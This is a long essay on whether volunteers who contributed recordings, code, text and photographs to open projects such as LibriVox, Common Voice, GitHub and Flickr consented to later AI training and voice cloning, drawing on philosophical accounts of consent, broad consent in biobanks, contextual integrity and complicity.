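The legal permission also has a gap. LibriVox released its recordings under the Public Domain Dedication, a forerunner of CC0, according to Creative Commons (2006). LibriVox's own explanation is almost entirely about copyright. It doesn't discuss whether readers who give up control over copies of a recording also give up the right to object when somebody makes their voice say something new. Some researchers now treat these as different permissions. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) created cloned speech from licensed recordings, but held that licences "do not themselves constitute consent for voice cloning". Because it had not asked the speakers, it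 restricted the cloned audio to approved, non-commercial research. Arata and Kurihara urge anyone who builds a product on their model to consider verifying speakers' consent. Their only comment about the LibriVox readers whose recordings trained the model is that the recordings are in the public domain.

### What LibriVox readers could have learned about speech technology

Readers did get one hint that their recordings could be used for speech recognition. In *Librivox data*, a visitor (October 2006) suggested LibriVox to VoxForge, a project that collects speech for open-source speech recognition, and pointed out that the printed books could serve as transcripts. Curators later built LibriSpeech in essentially this way. The following May, another participant worried that readers were throwing away their uncompressed originals without knowing that VoxForge wanted them, and proposed a short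 message on LibriVox's upload page. A VoxForge organiser wrote to McGuire, who referred him to the LibriVox community, and a link to VoxForge was up within about a day.

LibriVox's *How to Send Your Recording* still invited readers after August 2013, the date of a video on the page, to help "our friends at VoxForge" by sending them the original audio and the text. A reader who reached the end of the upload instructions would therefore have known that recorded speech could train a speech recogniser. But LibriVox presented this as an optional second donation. A reader who ignored the invitation might well have assumed that their recording would not be used this way, although on the day the link went up the VoxForge organiser reported progress towards "mass conversions" of LibriVox audiobooks.

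Three months later, on 9 August 2007, kmaclean (2007) reported in *Automatic Segmentation of LibriVox Audio* on Interslice, a project to build synthetic voices automatically from large public-domain collections such as LibriVox. The notice with the rap song dates from the same month. Interslice was far from cloning a stranger's voice from three seconds of speech, and the volunteers who maintained LibriVox's website may never have heard of it. But speech engineers were already discussing synthetic voices, the use that seems most obviously missing from the list.

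LibriVox volunteers eventually discussed it too, in an undated forum thread titled *Synthetic voices from Librivox recordings*. A participant mentions the rule that books must have appeared before 1923, which stopped applying in the United States in 2019, so the thread probably predates that year. One volunteer distinguished between knowing what "public domain" means and facing its practical implications. Another suspected that volunteer readers hear so much about the copyright of the books that they don't think about the status of their own recordings. A third said that if anyone could make an honest penny from his reading, the thought would keep him warm all day.

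Even a use that LibriVox has explained clearly can upset people who know the rules. In *Librivox books on sale*, a thread from 2022, a reader who understood that the recordings were in the public domain was annoyed to find them for sale all over the internet, and asked if anyone could stop it. An administrator replied, "No." LibriVox had by then been mentioning resale for at least fifteen years. Readers are unlikely to have worked out for themselves a use that LibriVox had not listed.

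### Common Voice

Contributors to Common Voice know that they are helping to train machines. In its FAQ, Mozilla tells them that people who want to build voice applications can use the dataset for machine learning, and that it wants to serve speakers whom commercial datasets neglect. Mozilla's *Sharing our Common Voices*, which announced the first multi-language release in 2019, describes a "promise of openness" to startups, researchers and anyone else interested in voice technology. That release contained about 1,400 hours of recordings from more than 42,000 people and was licensed under CC0. Mozilla's text for translators includes the recording website's prompts "Have you read our Terms?" and "Ready to donate your voice?"

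Mozilla describes narrower uses than the permission allows. In its appeal to contributors, it mentions phone assistants, wearable healthcare devices and language practice. In a 2019 paper, the Mozilla Foundation's team wrote that it had designed the corpus for speech recognition but that the corpus could be useful for other purposes, such as identifying languages. The term "voice applications" is broad enough to include speech synthesis, but Mozilla does not warn in the FAQ or the appeal that somebody could use a recording to imitate the contributor.

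Mozilla has put more effort into protecting contributors' identities. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry entry, *Mozilla Common Voice dataset*, Mozilla stores personal information without distributing it, and keeps a list of people who download the dataset so it can handle requests to delete recordings. Downloaders also had to promise not to try to identify the speakers.

The scope of that promise was unclear. In the forum thread *Speaker IDs for Speaker Identification Model*, a group of developers asked whether it stopped them from training a system to recognise speakers in other audio, noting that researchers had already published such work using Common Voice. The project's representative wanted to consult the legal team, but encouraged a broad reading that would rule out matching a contributor's separate clips. A contributor who had heard of the promise might have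 expected it to prevent all of these uses.

Access has since become stricter. Downloaders used to need only an email address. Since October 2025, Mozilla has offered the datasets only through its Mozilla Data Collective platform, where developers must open an account and accept new terms. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* are a binding contract with anyone who uses the platform. The data is still under CC0, according to a summary of the privacy notice on the contracts website git.law (2025). The contract can't bind people who obtained their copies earlier and never agreed to it, so it gives the earliest contributors the least protection.

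### Notices that mention imitation

A warning about voice cloning can be short. *Timers and Such* (2021), which describes a small dataset of spoken commands, reproduces the consent form that participants had to accept before recording. The form includes the warning that "someone could use your voice samples to imitate you". The paper appeared almost two years before Microsoft presented VALL-E, a model that can clone voices.

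The form adds that the risk is lower because the researchers neither record nor release participants' identities. This is partly right, since a fraudster with an anonymous clip doesn't know whose relatives to phone. But friends and colleagues can recognise a voice without a name attached, so *HEAR Who Said What* does not regard numbered speakers as fully anonymous.

In its undated *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy*, the French non-profit laboratory Kyutai asks donors for two separate consents. One lets Kyutai train its own text-to-speech models on the recording, and the other lets it publish the recording in an open dataset. Donors can give either or both. Kyutai tells them that users of the dataset may copy their voice and make it "say things that you never said". It forbids unlawful uses but admits that it will have very limited means to enforce this. It advises people who don't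 want anyone to copy their voice to refuse both consents.

Donors can withdraw later, and Kyutai promises to then delete the recording from its own database and the public dataset. It requires other users to check for withdrawals but can't guarantee that they will comply. Kyutai also lists any company that takes over its activities as a possible recipient. A similar change gave the Pokémon Go scans a new owner.

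Kyutai doesn't explain what happens to a model already trained on a recording if the donor later withdraws the recording. It mentions that its models will "faithfully reproduce any voice recorded", but its warnings all concern the donor's own voice. A donor who accepts the risk to their own voice might not want to help a model learn to copy other people's.

A project can also warn the people who download the data. *Ouvia* (2026), a dataset for testing speech translation, collected at most ten short clips from each paid participant. The paper notes that this is too little to train a good model of one speaker's voice, but that newer cloning methods need only a few seconds of audio. Anyone who requests the data must give an email address and acknowledge that it should not be used for voice cloning or for identifying speakers. Participants consented to public release, but a project that warns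 downloaders about cloning still has to tell its participants about it.

### Wikipedia, GitHub, iNaturalist and Flickr

Outside speech projects, contributors mostly encounter a licence. Wikipedia shows a notice next to the button that publishes an edit, telling editors that they irrevocably release their text under a Creative Commons attribution and share-alike licence and under the GNU Free Documentation License, an older copyleft licence for texts. Wikipedia used only the older licence until 2009, and moved to version 4.0 of the Creative Commons one in 2023. For years the notice also advised people not to submit writing if they didn't want others to edit it mercilessly and redistribute it. The present version is shorter and uses more legal language. "Redistribute" fairly describes another website copying an article, but it would not lead an editor to expect that the text would be used to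 train a chatbot.

GitHub users choose the licence under which others may use their code, and they also grant GitHub certain rights. The terms in force when GitHub announced Copilot, its coding assistant, in June 2021 let the company store, parse and analyse users' code to provide the service and improve it over time. They gave a search index as an example and explicitly barred GitHub from selling the code. GitHub kept this wording when it began to charge for Copilot in 2022. People disagree about whether charging for a model trained on code amounts to selling the code. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive when it announced Copilot, argued that training on public data is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. If he was right, an AI developer does not need the programmers' permission, and the wording they accepted has little bearing on whether the training is legal.

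iNaturalist asks new users whether they want to license their photographs and observations so that scientists can use them. The usual choice is an attribution licence that excludes commercial use, though users can pick a more or less restrictive one. iNaturalist also informs its contributors in a way that none of the other projects can. The species names that its app suggests let contributors see for themselves that a model has learned from earlier photographs. They are less likely to notice the models that predict where a species lives.

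Photos on Flickr are "all rights reserved" by default. Users can instead choose a Creative Commons licence from a menu, with options that differ on credit, commercial use, adaptations and sharing on the same terms. Flickr added options for CC0 and public-domain works in 2015. A photographer could forbid commercial use, but the menu had no option for analysing the faces in a picture. It was shown only to the photographer, not to the people in the picture, such as guests at a wedding.

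| Project | Stated purpose | Permission granted | Warning given | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriVox | Free audiobooks | Any use, without credit | Commercial and offensive reuse, no control | Speech recognition, voice cloning |
| Common Voice | Voice technology for more people | CC0 | None about imitation in the FAQ | Speech recognition, speaker recognition research |
| Kyutai | Speech models and an open voice dataset | Separate consent for each | Imitation, weak enforcement, imperfect withdrawal | Both uses planned from the start |
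| Wikipedia | Free encyclopaedia | Reuse with credit, on the same terms | In older notices, merciless editing and redistribution | Language models |
| GitHub | Hosting and sharing code | User's chosen licence, plus rights for GitHub | None about training before Copilot | Coding models |
| iNaturalist | Recording nature, helping science | User's choice, usually non-commercial | None about models in the licence choice | Species identification, range maps |
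| Flickr | Sharing photographs | User's choice, all rights reserved by default | None about faces in the licence menu | Face recognition |

### Did the projects deceive anyone?

In Content Engine's 2025 press release *VoiceProductions and BELVA Push for Regulation to Protect Voice Rights*, VoiceProductions and the Belgian voice artists' union BELVA argue that LibriVox's volunteer readers agreed to public access "intended for educational and nonprofit use", that nobody mentioned AI, and that none of the readers consented to commercial systems using their voices.

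A project deceives its contributors if it leads them to believe something it knows is false about how others may use their contributions. LibriVox told readers in 2007 that people could sell the recordings and use them in commercials, and its founder defended commercial use at length the next year, so the first part of the artists' argument fails. The second part is roughly correct because the public domain page doesn't mention AI, although the VoxForge invitation did mention speech recognition. But an omission is deceptive only if it is intended to mislead, and nothing suggests that LibriVox intended this.

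LibriVox did not necessarily tell its volunteer readers everything, which would have required a notice covering all four elements as fully as the project's knowledge allowed. It came reasonably close for someone who joined in 2006. It could hardly have described a technology that didn't yet exist, and it did make clear that there were no limits on how the recordings could be used.

The claim is much weaker for someone who joined in 2024. By then developers had been training speech recognisers on LibriVox recordings for about ten years and speech synthesisers for at least six. LibriVox's list of known uses of its recordings includes neither. Volunteers have edited the page in the meantime, replacing the 1923 cut-off date for old books with a moving one. The most likely explanation for the omission is neglect by a volunteer organisation with other things to do, but one sentence would have been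 enough to mention both uses.

Common Voice contributors have less reason to complain about AI in general, because Mozilla asked for their voices specifically to train machines. They have more reason to complain that Mozilla didn't warn them about voice imitation, since it employed people who understood the field. By 2021, the makers of a much smaller dataset had thought imitation worth mentioning. Kyutai came closest to telling donors everything, at least about the risks to themselves.

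Wikipedia, iNaturalist and Flickr described their permissions accurately but left contributors to imagine the uses. GitHub is a harder case because the company that wrote the terms also built the product. A programmer who read in 2020 that GitHub might analyse code to improve its service would probably have thought of better search, and GitHub was far better placed than LibriVox to know whether other uses were planned. Whether GitHub acted in bad faith depends on what it was planning when it wrote the clause, and the clause alone can't establish that.

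The dispute does not cover the people in the Flickr photographs. Flickr never addressed them, so it neither informed nor deceived them, and the photographer who ticked the licence box may not have informed them either.

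## Whether consent covers a use nobody had imagined

Developers who train voice models on LibriVox recordings can defend themselves with a short argument from permission:

1. By releasing a recording into the public domain, the reader permitted everyone to use it in any way.
2. Voice cloning is a way of using the recording.
3. So the reader consented to voice cloning.

The voice artists behind the Content Engine press release argue the opposite. Nobody mentioned AI to the readers, so none of them consented to it. That can't be right as it stands, because it implies that consent covers only listed uses. LibriVox's notice doesn't mention using recordings to fall asleep, but a person who falls asleep to a chapter of *Middlemarch* doesn't wrong the volunteer who read it. The argument from permission is harder to fault, but both of its premises contain an ambiguous word.

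Permitting a use can mean giving up the legal right to object to it, or making it morally acceptable. People often do one without the other. Someone who throws out an old diary may lose any legal claim to it, but a neighbour who reads it aloud at a street party still treats them badly. A public domain dedication gives up legal rights, mainly copyright. Whether it also removes any moral complaint depends on what the volunteer reader agreed to. A developer might reply that training on a public recording wrongs nobody, just as an acting student wrongs nobody by listening to it. If so, the developer never needed consent and can drop the argument from permission.

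"Voice cloning" covers at least three activities. A developer may train a general model on a LibriVox reader's recordings, along with those of thousands of other people. Someone may then give the model a few seconds of that reader's recordings to make it speak in the reader's voice. Someone may also use the model to copy the voice of a person with no connection to LibriVox.

Training is plainly a use of the recording. Copying the reader's voice also uses the recording, but it exploits the voice itself as well. In the Copyright Alliance's *Community Partner Spotlight*, the National Association of Voice Actors distinguishes between owning a sound file and owning the rights to the "voice print" in it, and gives LibriVox as its example. Copying a stranger's voice uses the model and a clip of the stranger, who has the most reason to object, and no LibriVox reader can waive that objection. So even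 if the argument from permission succeeds, it justifies at most what developers do to the readers themselves.

### What fixes the scope of consent

The scope of consent is the set of actions that a person's consent makes permissible. The philosopher Tom Dougherty examines several accounts of what determines that scope in *The Scope of Consent* (2021).

On one account, consent covers whatever the person intends to permit. Consent is supposed to give people control over what others may do to them, and they would lose some of that control if other people's interpretations counted instead. People often intend to permit things they have never thought of, because their intentions are general. A host who tells a guest to take anything from the fridge permits the guest to eat a cheese the host had forgotten about, but not to take the insulin, even though "anything" literally includes it.

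Basing consent on intentions is a problem because other people can't see them. In the forum thread *Donation taken from Librivox and sold on Apple Books!*, a volunteer accepts the use of LibriVox audio on YouTube but considers it wrong to sell the audio through Apple Books, especially under an invented narrator's name. Suppose a volunteer had privately meant from the start to allow only free use. The intention account then implies that the seller acted without consent, even though LibriVox had publicly announced that anyone could sell the recordings. That seems unfair to an honest seller, though perhaps not to one who invents narrators.

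A communication account avoids this result by limiting consent to what the person successfully conveys to whoever relies on it, so unspoken reservations don't count. This works well when two people are talking directly. But a public domain dedication is addressed to everybody, including developers who will download the recordings years later from someone else's dataset and may never see LibriVox's notice. If consent requires the two sides to understand each other, it is unclear whether those developers have received it.

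Dougherty himself defends an evidential account. In his view, consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how others may act, and its scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. Roughly, consent covers what other people could reasonably take the person to be allowing, given the words, the setting and what each side can be expected to know. The guest leaves the insulin alone because the host was obviously offering food. The account explains why an unspoken reservation doesn't narrow a person's consent, and why consent doesn't always extend to everything the words literally cover. It leaves open how strong the evidence must be, and a developer who gains from a generous interpretation has a motive to accept weak evidence.

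The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different problem in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003). People consent to an act under a particular description, and their consent need not extend to the same act under another description. Oedipus agreed to marry Jocasta without agreeing to marry his mother. A patient can agree to one thing without agreeing to what follows from it, if the patient doesn't see the connection. "Anyone may use my recording however they wish" arguably entails "anyone may use my recording to build a machine that imitates voices", but a volunteer who didn't notice the entailment may have agreed only to the first.

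Taken too far, this argument would make consent impossible, because one can always describe an act in more detail. O'Neill accepted that no consent can be completely specific. Her account therefore needs a way to tell which descriptions matter. Plausibly, they are the ones that would have given the person a reason to refuse. For example, consent to a CD still holds if its case turns out to be green, because the color would have given nobody a reason to refuse.

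### One reader, two uses

A hypothetical LibriVox volunteer recorded twelve chapters in 2008 because she wanted blind people to have more novels. She had read LibriVox's notice that recordings could end up in a rap song or a pornographic film, and thought, "Fine, they can do what they like." If asked about talking machines, she would have thought of railway announcements.

| Account | Did she consent to training a general voice model? | Did she consent to a synthetic copy of her own voice? |
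|---|---|---|
| Intention | Yes, if she meant "what they like" literally; no, if she meant playing, cutting and selling the chapters | Probably not |
| Communication | Yes, if developers count as having received the message | Doubtful, since the notice was about recordings |
| Evidence | Probably yes | Probably not |
| O'Neill's descriptions | Not under that description | Not under that description |

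The accounts disagree mainly about training. On the evidential account, the developer has a good case because LibriVox urged its volunteers to let go, its founder publicly hoped that people would do new things with the recordings, and the reader went ahead. O'Neill's point favours the reader if the description she missed would have mattered to her. It might not have, since someone who doesn't mind appearing in a violent rap song may not mind being a tiny part of a speech program either.

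There is much more agreement about making a synthetic copy of a volunteer reader's voice. All of LibriVox's examples left her words as she had spoken them. A developer who wants to make her say something new has plenty of evidence that she gave up control of the files, but hardly any that she was willing to be impersonated. Her permission is therefore a fairly strong argument for allowing training, but a weak one for allowing developers to copy her voice.

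Whether a use had been imagined depends on whose knowledge counts. Speech engineers such as kmaclean were discussing synthetic voices before our reader recorded anything, but that is little evidence of what a volunteer elsewhere was agreeing to. By 2024, however, newspapers were covering cloned voices, so a reader who joined then and released recordings for any use had at least an opportunity to think about cloning.

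### Knowing the rule and facing its consequences

LibriVox volunteers discussed the problem long before voice cloning became cheap. Their thread *Synthetic voices from Librivox recordings* probably dates from 2011, more than a decade before Microsoft presented VALL-E. The thread is undated, but its number in the forum falls between those of *Librivox Community Podcasts*, a thread about the podcasts for 2011, and *LibriVox Community Podcast Planning*, which contains posts last edited in January 2012.

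The distinction one volunteer drew there between knowing the rule and facing its implications matters for consent. A reader could correctly define "public domain" and still never have considered what it means for their own voice.

Shock doesn't prove a lack of consent, though. People often dislike the results of things they agreed to, and the volunteer who objected to Apple Books may be one of them. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether repeating the original notice answers the complaint. If a volunteer is upset that a stranger is selling their chapters, an administrator can point to the sentence about selling. But if a stranger has made the volunteer's voice recite an advertisement they never read, the administrator can point only to the general rule, and the volunteer can reply that they hadn't understood it to allow this.

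Not everyone minded. Andy Minter, the reader who liked the thought of somebody earning an honest penny from his work, compared reading for LibriVox to playing sport in public. He did it because he enjoyed it, he wasn't ashamed of it, and if others watched, so much the better. He wrote this in a thread about synthetic voices, so he presumably had them in mind. His attitude is about as close as anyone comes to consenting to any use, and it didn't depend on knowing what future technologies would do with his recordings.

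In early 2024 a game developer presented the volunteers with a real case. He explained in *Plato's Socrates, Librivox readers and AI* that he was turning Plato's works into a free visual novel, a game that is mostly illustrated dialogue. He had cloned the voices of LibriVox readers for the characters, and he listed five of the readers by their forum names. His software, Tortoise, needs at least three samples of a voice, each about ten seconds long. He had gone to LibriVox first because of its permissive licence. He now hoped for the readers' blessing and offered to credit them.

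One of the five, known on the forum as redrun, was delighted and would have liked to join the project, but without a credit, so they could choose who in their life heard about it. Another volunteer hoped that a public domain release doesn't surrender the rights to one's likeness, and thought people should seek explicit permission. A third was "very nervous" because the synthetic voice might read badly or read something the volunteer found immoral, and because some LibriVox readers also narrate for a living. An administrator answered that the developer had acted legally under current American law.

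The administrator addressed whether the cloning was legal, but the nervous volunteers were asking whether it was right. Redrun approved only after the cloning. That approval can settle any grievance redrun may have had, but it can't show that the developer had consent when he made the voices, and it doesn't cover the other four readers. Redrun suggested asking for willing readers to replace any who didn't approve. With only five voices, the developer could have done this by posting on the forum and waiting for replies. He released the game soon afterwards and credited only LibriVox.

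The developer cared about the risks. He had seen people, mostly women, break down after somebody made deepfakes of them, and he thought onlookers underestimate what it is like to see or hear oneself doing something shameful. He also remarked that anyone who has given an interview or made a podcast is exposed. That is true, but it is a reason to worry about them too, and it doesn't make a LibriVox release count as consent.

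### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades with blood and tissue. A biobank stores samples for studies that nobody has designed yet, and asking every donor again before each study would be slow and expensive. Many biobanks therefore rely on broad consent, in which donors agree to a wide class of future uses that have not yet been specified. UK Biobank recruited half a million people on this basis between 2006 and 2010, for "health-related research".

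Hansson and colleagues defended broad consent in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2006, provided that the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics committee approves each new study. The Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason had objected in 2004 that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general, so it is misleading to call agreement to unplanned research "informed consent." The two positions are closer than they sound, because under Hansson's conditions donors choose to trust a committee to judge future studies rather than judging the studies themselves.

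The Havasupai case shows how a broad consent form can fail. From 1990, members of this small tribe in the Grand Canyon gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. They were worried about diabetes, which was common among them, and believed the research was about that. The form referred to "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration results contradicted the tribe's account of its own origins. In 2010 the university paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the samples, so no court decided whether the consent had covered these studies. Judged by the form alone, it covered at least the work on schizophrenia, but on an evidential account the conversations and the reason for the tribe's interest should count too, in which case it probably covered little beyond diabetes.

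LibriVox's readers are in a different position, since the notice and the setting both indicated a very wide permission. A closer comparison is the Personal Genome Project, which the geneticist George Church started at Harvard in 2005. Its participants publish their genomes and medical details for anyone to use. Lunshof and colleagues described its "open consent" in *Nature Reviews Genetics* in 2008. The project promises neither anonymity nor confidentiality, because it doesn't believe it could keep such a promise. Its consent form lists risks such as someone making synthetic DNA from a participant's sequence and planting it at a crime scene, and warns that there may be others that no one can predict. Applicants must get a perfect score on an entrance exam to enrol.

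This partly answers O'Neill's objection. "Uses that nobody can now foresee" is itself a description, and a person who passes the exam has agreed to something under that description. People knowingly take unknown risks in other parts of life too, such as when they emigrate. But it is still unclear how much such agreement is worth. Consent is valuable partly because it lets people check a proposal against their own interests, which they cannot do when the uses are unknown. Broad consent compensates for this by putting a committee between the donor and the researcher. Open consent has no such committee and relies on the donor having understood that.

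LibriVox practises something like open consent, but without the genome project's exam. Its notice was as candid about the loss of control as the genome project's form. But the form's crime-scene example makes applicants imagine someone fabricating evidence about them, whereas LibriVox's examples only made readers imagine a genuine recording being placed alongside something objectionable. Even a far-fetched example can extend what people consent to if it illustrates the right kind of misuse.

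Brain recordings now raise the same problem. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe AI models trained on brain scans and EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Some of the data comes from clinical research done decades ago, and developers may combine it with data from commercial devices. Older models were each trained for one task, such as detecting epileptic seizures, on data that experts had labelled for it. The newer models learn by predicting missing stretches of unlabelled recordings, much as a voice model predicts the next sound. They can then do new tasks after seeing very few examples. BrainWave, for example, needed only five examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease and fewer than ten to identify children with ADHD.

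A researcher could have told a patient what the older type of model was for, but can't do that with the newer type because developers choose many of its tasks after training. Hanley and colleagues think brain data has a stronger claim to protection than text or images, partly because patients and research volunteers gave it under strict rules. They suggest relying less on ownership and copyright and more on stewardship, dignity and collective governance. Biobanks use roughly the same solution for a similar reason, which is that donors can't evaluate future uses, so somebody answerable to them should.

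Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can consent to the use of their data for training but can't meaningfully consent to everything a model may then produce. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In one of their examples, a voice actor agrees to let recordings be used for audiobook narration, and the resulting model could make the same voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. They add that withdrawing consent later achieves little, since removing one person's influence from a trained model is very difficult.

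The example is convincing because the actor agreed to audiobooks and nothing else. But the argument seems too strong as a general claim about outputs. Someone who lends out a guitar can't foresee every song played on it, and the loan is still valid. People need to understand the kind of thing that may happen, and Kyutai's warning that users could make a donor's voice say things the donor never said explains that. A donor who reads it and goes ahead has consented to a large class of outputs without seeing any of them. Pistilli and Trevelin's argument is stronger where nobody had described the kind of output when the person agreed, as with LibriVox's early readers. Their point about withdrawal also gives developers a reason to be cautious when the evidence of consent is weak, because they can't easily undo a mistake.

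### The people in the photographs

Consent removes only the objections of the person who gives it. Some people can consent for others, as parents do for small children, but a photographer normally can't consent for the people in a photograph. A Creative Commons licence on a wedding photograph lets strangers copy the photographer's work, but if the guests have grounds to object to having their faces measured, the licence doesn't remove those grounds.

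In March 2019 Olivia Solon of NBC News told some Flickr users that their photographs were in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset. Greg Peverill-Conti, a public relations executive in Boston, had more than 700 pictures in it and said none of the people he had photographed knew about it. Georg Holzer, an Austrian entrepreneur, had chosen Creative Commons licences so that artists and non-profits could use his pictures for free. He accepted that face recognition had good uses but said he could never approve of its widespread adoption.

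Holzer was complaining about how someone had used work he had shared himself. His position resembles a LibriVox reader's, and he arguably communicated a wider permission than he had in mind. Peverill-Conti was objecting on behalf of the people in his pictures. Even the most generous reading of his licence doesn't answer that complaint, because those people hadn't granted a licence.

IBM replied that it was committed to protecting people's privacy and would remove photographs on request. NBC found that getting a picture removed was almost impossible, because photographers had to send IBM links to the pictures and IBM had not published a list of the ones it had. A wedding guest who had never seen the photograph would have had even less chance of getting it removed. An offer to remove pictures also differs from asking for permission, since it treats everyone who hasn't heard of the dataset as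 if they had agreed.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers an explanation of what went wrong for the guests that doesn't rely on consent. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people want information to move in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it, not just to stay secret. She calls this contextual integrity. Whether a flow of information is suitable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. If a doctor tells a patient's employer about a drinking problem the patient disclosed in confidence, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed. Consent is only one possible set of terms. For example, doctors must report some infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees.

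When a guest poses for a wedding photograph, the photographer usually shares it with friends, and perhaps with anyone who browses a photo-sharing site, for people to look at. When IBM uses the same photograph, the recipients are researchers, the information includes measurements of the guest's face, and the purpose is to improve machines that identify people. Nearly everything about the use has changed, and Nissenbaum's main contribution is to show that a defender of the dataset can't settle the matter by saying that the photographs were already online.

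On her account, a new flow of information can break existing norms and still be justified if it serves important values, including those of the setting itself, since otherwise no setting could ever change. IBM's aim of reducing bias counts in its favour. Whether that aim was enough is a matter of judgement, and people at IBM, rather than those pictured, made it.

Her approach is less helpful for LibriVox, whose own norm is that anyone may do anything with the recordings. A curator who downloads 50,000 hours of them is arguably following that norm. When copying a reader's voice is wrong, it is mostly because the copy misrepresents the reader, and a false statement in someone's voice is not really information about them that has ended up in the wrong place. The theory works better for people who never recorded for LibriVox. If a fraudster clones someone's voice from three seconds of a phone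 call and uses it to ring their mother, the voice has left the setting in which the speaker used it. But the fraudster causes that breach, whichever recordings the model was trained on.

### Whether contributors would have agreed

Nobody asked the early contributors about voice or face models, so developers might instead consider what they would have said. Doctors do this when they operate on unconscious patients, because the patient would presumably agree but can't answer, and waiting could be fatal. Developers are rarely under that kind of pressure, and they could reach many of the contributors by email, though contacting several thousand LibriVox readers would take much more work than contacting a few.

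The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and the same seems true of hypothetical consent. Even if my neighbour would have lent me the car, that doesn't mean he did. But guessing what people would have said can help us interpret what they did say. If nearly all LibriVox readers would have agreed to AI training, it is more reasonable to read their general permission as including it. If most would have been appalled, a developer who knew this could hardly rely on the wording of that permission.

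Survey evidence might therefore be useful, and at first glance it is bad for developers. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, report that 90 per cent of the public and 64 per cent of AI practitioners oppose training without consent, while 4 and 31 per cent accept it. They discuss this as a finding about copyrighted material, but their question was broader and didn't mention copyright. They asked whether companies should be able to train models on "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent".

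The samples are small and far from random. There were 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, so the figures in favour represent about 9 and 24 people respectively. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site for exchanging survey answers, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. They collected the answers in 2025. The survey was in English, most respondents were European, and 30 per cent of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance within these samples, but the exact percentages may not hold for any wider population.

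The question also fits some contributors much better than others. It comes close to describing the wedding guests, whose faces were publicly available and who had consented to nothing, but it doesn't describe LibriVox readers, who explicitly agreed to any use. A respondent could oppose training on other people's social media posts and still think that a public domain release is all the consent a developer needs. Loakman and Lin also asked what companies should be allowed to do in general, not whether respondents would hand over their own recordings. Redrun might well have answered no to the survey and still said yes to the game developer. Finding out what LibriVox readers think of voice models would require asking them, which could be done on the forum the project still runs.

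## Whether contributors share responsibility for misuse

Suppose a fraudster uses a voice model trained partly on LibriVox recordings to copy a man's voice from his voicemail greeting, then phones the man's mother and persuades her to send £5,000 for an invented emergency. A volunteer who made some of those recordings may have consented to everything developers did with them, but her consent settles only her own complaints, not any the mother might have against her.

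To say that the volunteer shares responsibility could mean several things:

- causal contribution: her recording helped to bring the fraud about
- blame: she acted badly, and other people may resent it
- liability to repair: she owes the victim money, an apology or some other help
- regret: she has reason to feel bad about the fraud in a way that a bystander doesn't

A burglar's lookout usually contributes to the harm, is to blame for it and owes compensation, but these don't always go together. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder in good faith contributes to the burglary the neighbour commits with it, but isn't to blame. A would-be poisoner who buys sugar by mistake deserves blame but has harmed nobody. Parents may have to pay for a window that only their child broke.

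### The argument that contributors are complicit

The case against the volunteer is easy to state:

1. Contributors supplied an input, such as recordings.
2. The input enabled a harm, such as the fraud.
3. Anyone who supplies an input that enables a harm shares responsibility for it.
4. So contributors share responsibility for the harm.

LibriVox readers and Flickr photographers certainly supplied an input, but it is less clear whether that input enabled the harm. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Complicity comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, gives the example of smuggling a rifle past security to an assassin. This contribution is essential because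 the murder would not have happened without it in any similar situation. A back-up assassin's contribution is potentially essential, since the killing depends on him only if the first assassin fails.

Developers can build voice-cloning models from speech other than LibriVox's recordings, and any one volunteer's chapters matter far less than the whole collection. Usually nobody knows which model a particular fraudster used, so a fraud victim could rarely show that LibriVox recordings contributed to the loss.

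The third premise is false as it stands, because the phone company and the fraudster's parents also supplied enabling inputs without being accomplices. Parfit's draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988) discusses the claim that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child. Parfit thought this could be true only in the sense that they ought not to have done it if they had known the consequences. This implies no blame, because they couldn't have known. The premise needs a further condition to distinguish accomplices from everyone else whose actions contributed to a crime.

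The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases accountability on intention. Pauer-Studer explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) that Kutz holds people accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference" they make. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, about 8,000 men flew in 1,000 aircraft, and 999 aircraft would have killed just as many people. Each man could truthfully say he had made no difference, but Kutz thinks they were accountable anyway because each had joined in bombing the city.

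Under Kutz's principle, a volunteer can't clear herself of responsibility just by pointing out how little her recording mattered. But the principle applies only to what she meant to take part in, which was making free audiobooks.

People sometimes describe their part in a project too narrowly. Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory who works on technology that the Defense Department is funding and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. A LibriVox reader who says "I only read novels" has a much better defence, because reading a novel aloud makes sense without any voice model. A Common Voice contributor is a little closer to Miriam, because they knowingly helped build voice technology, though not technology for fraud.

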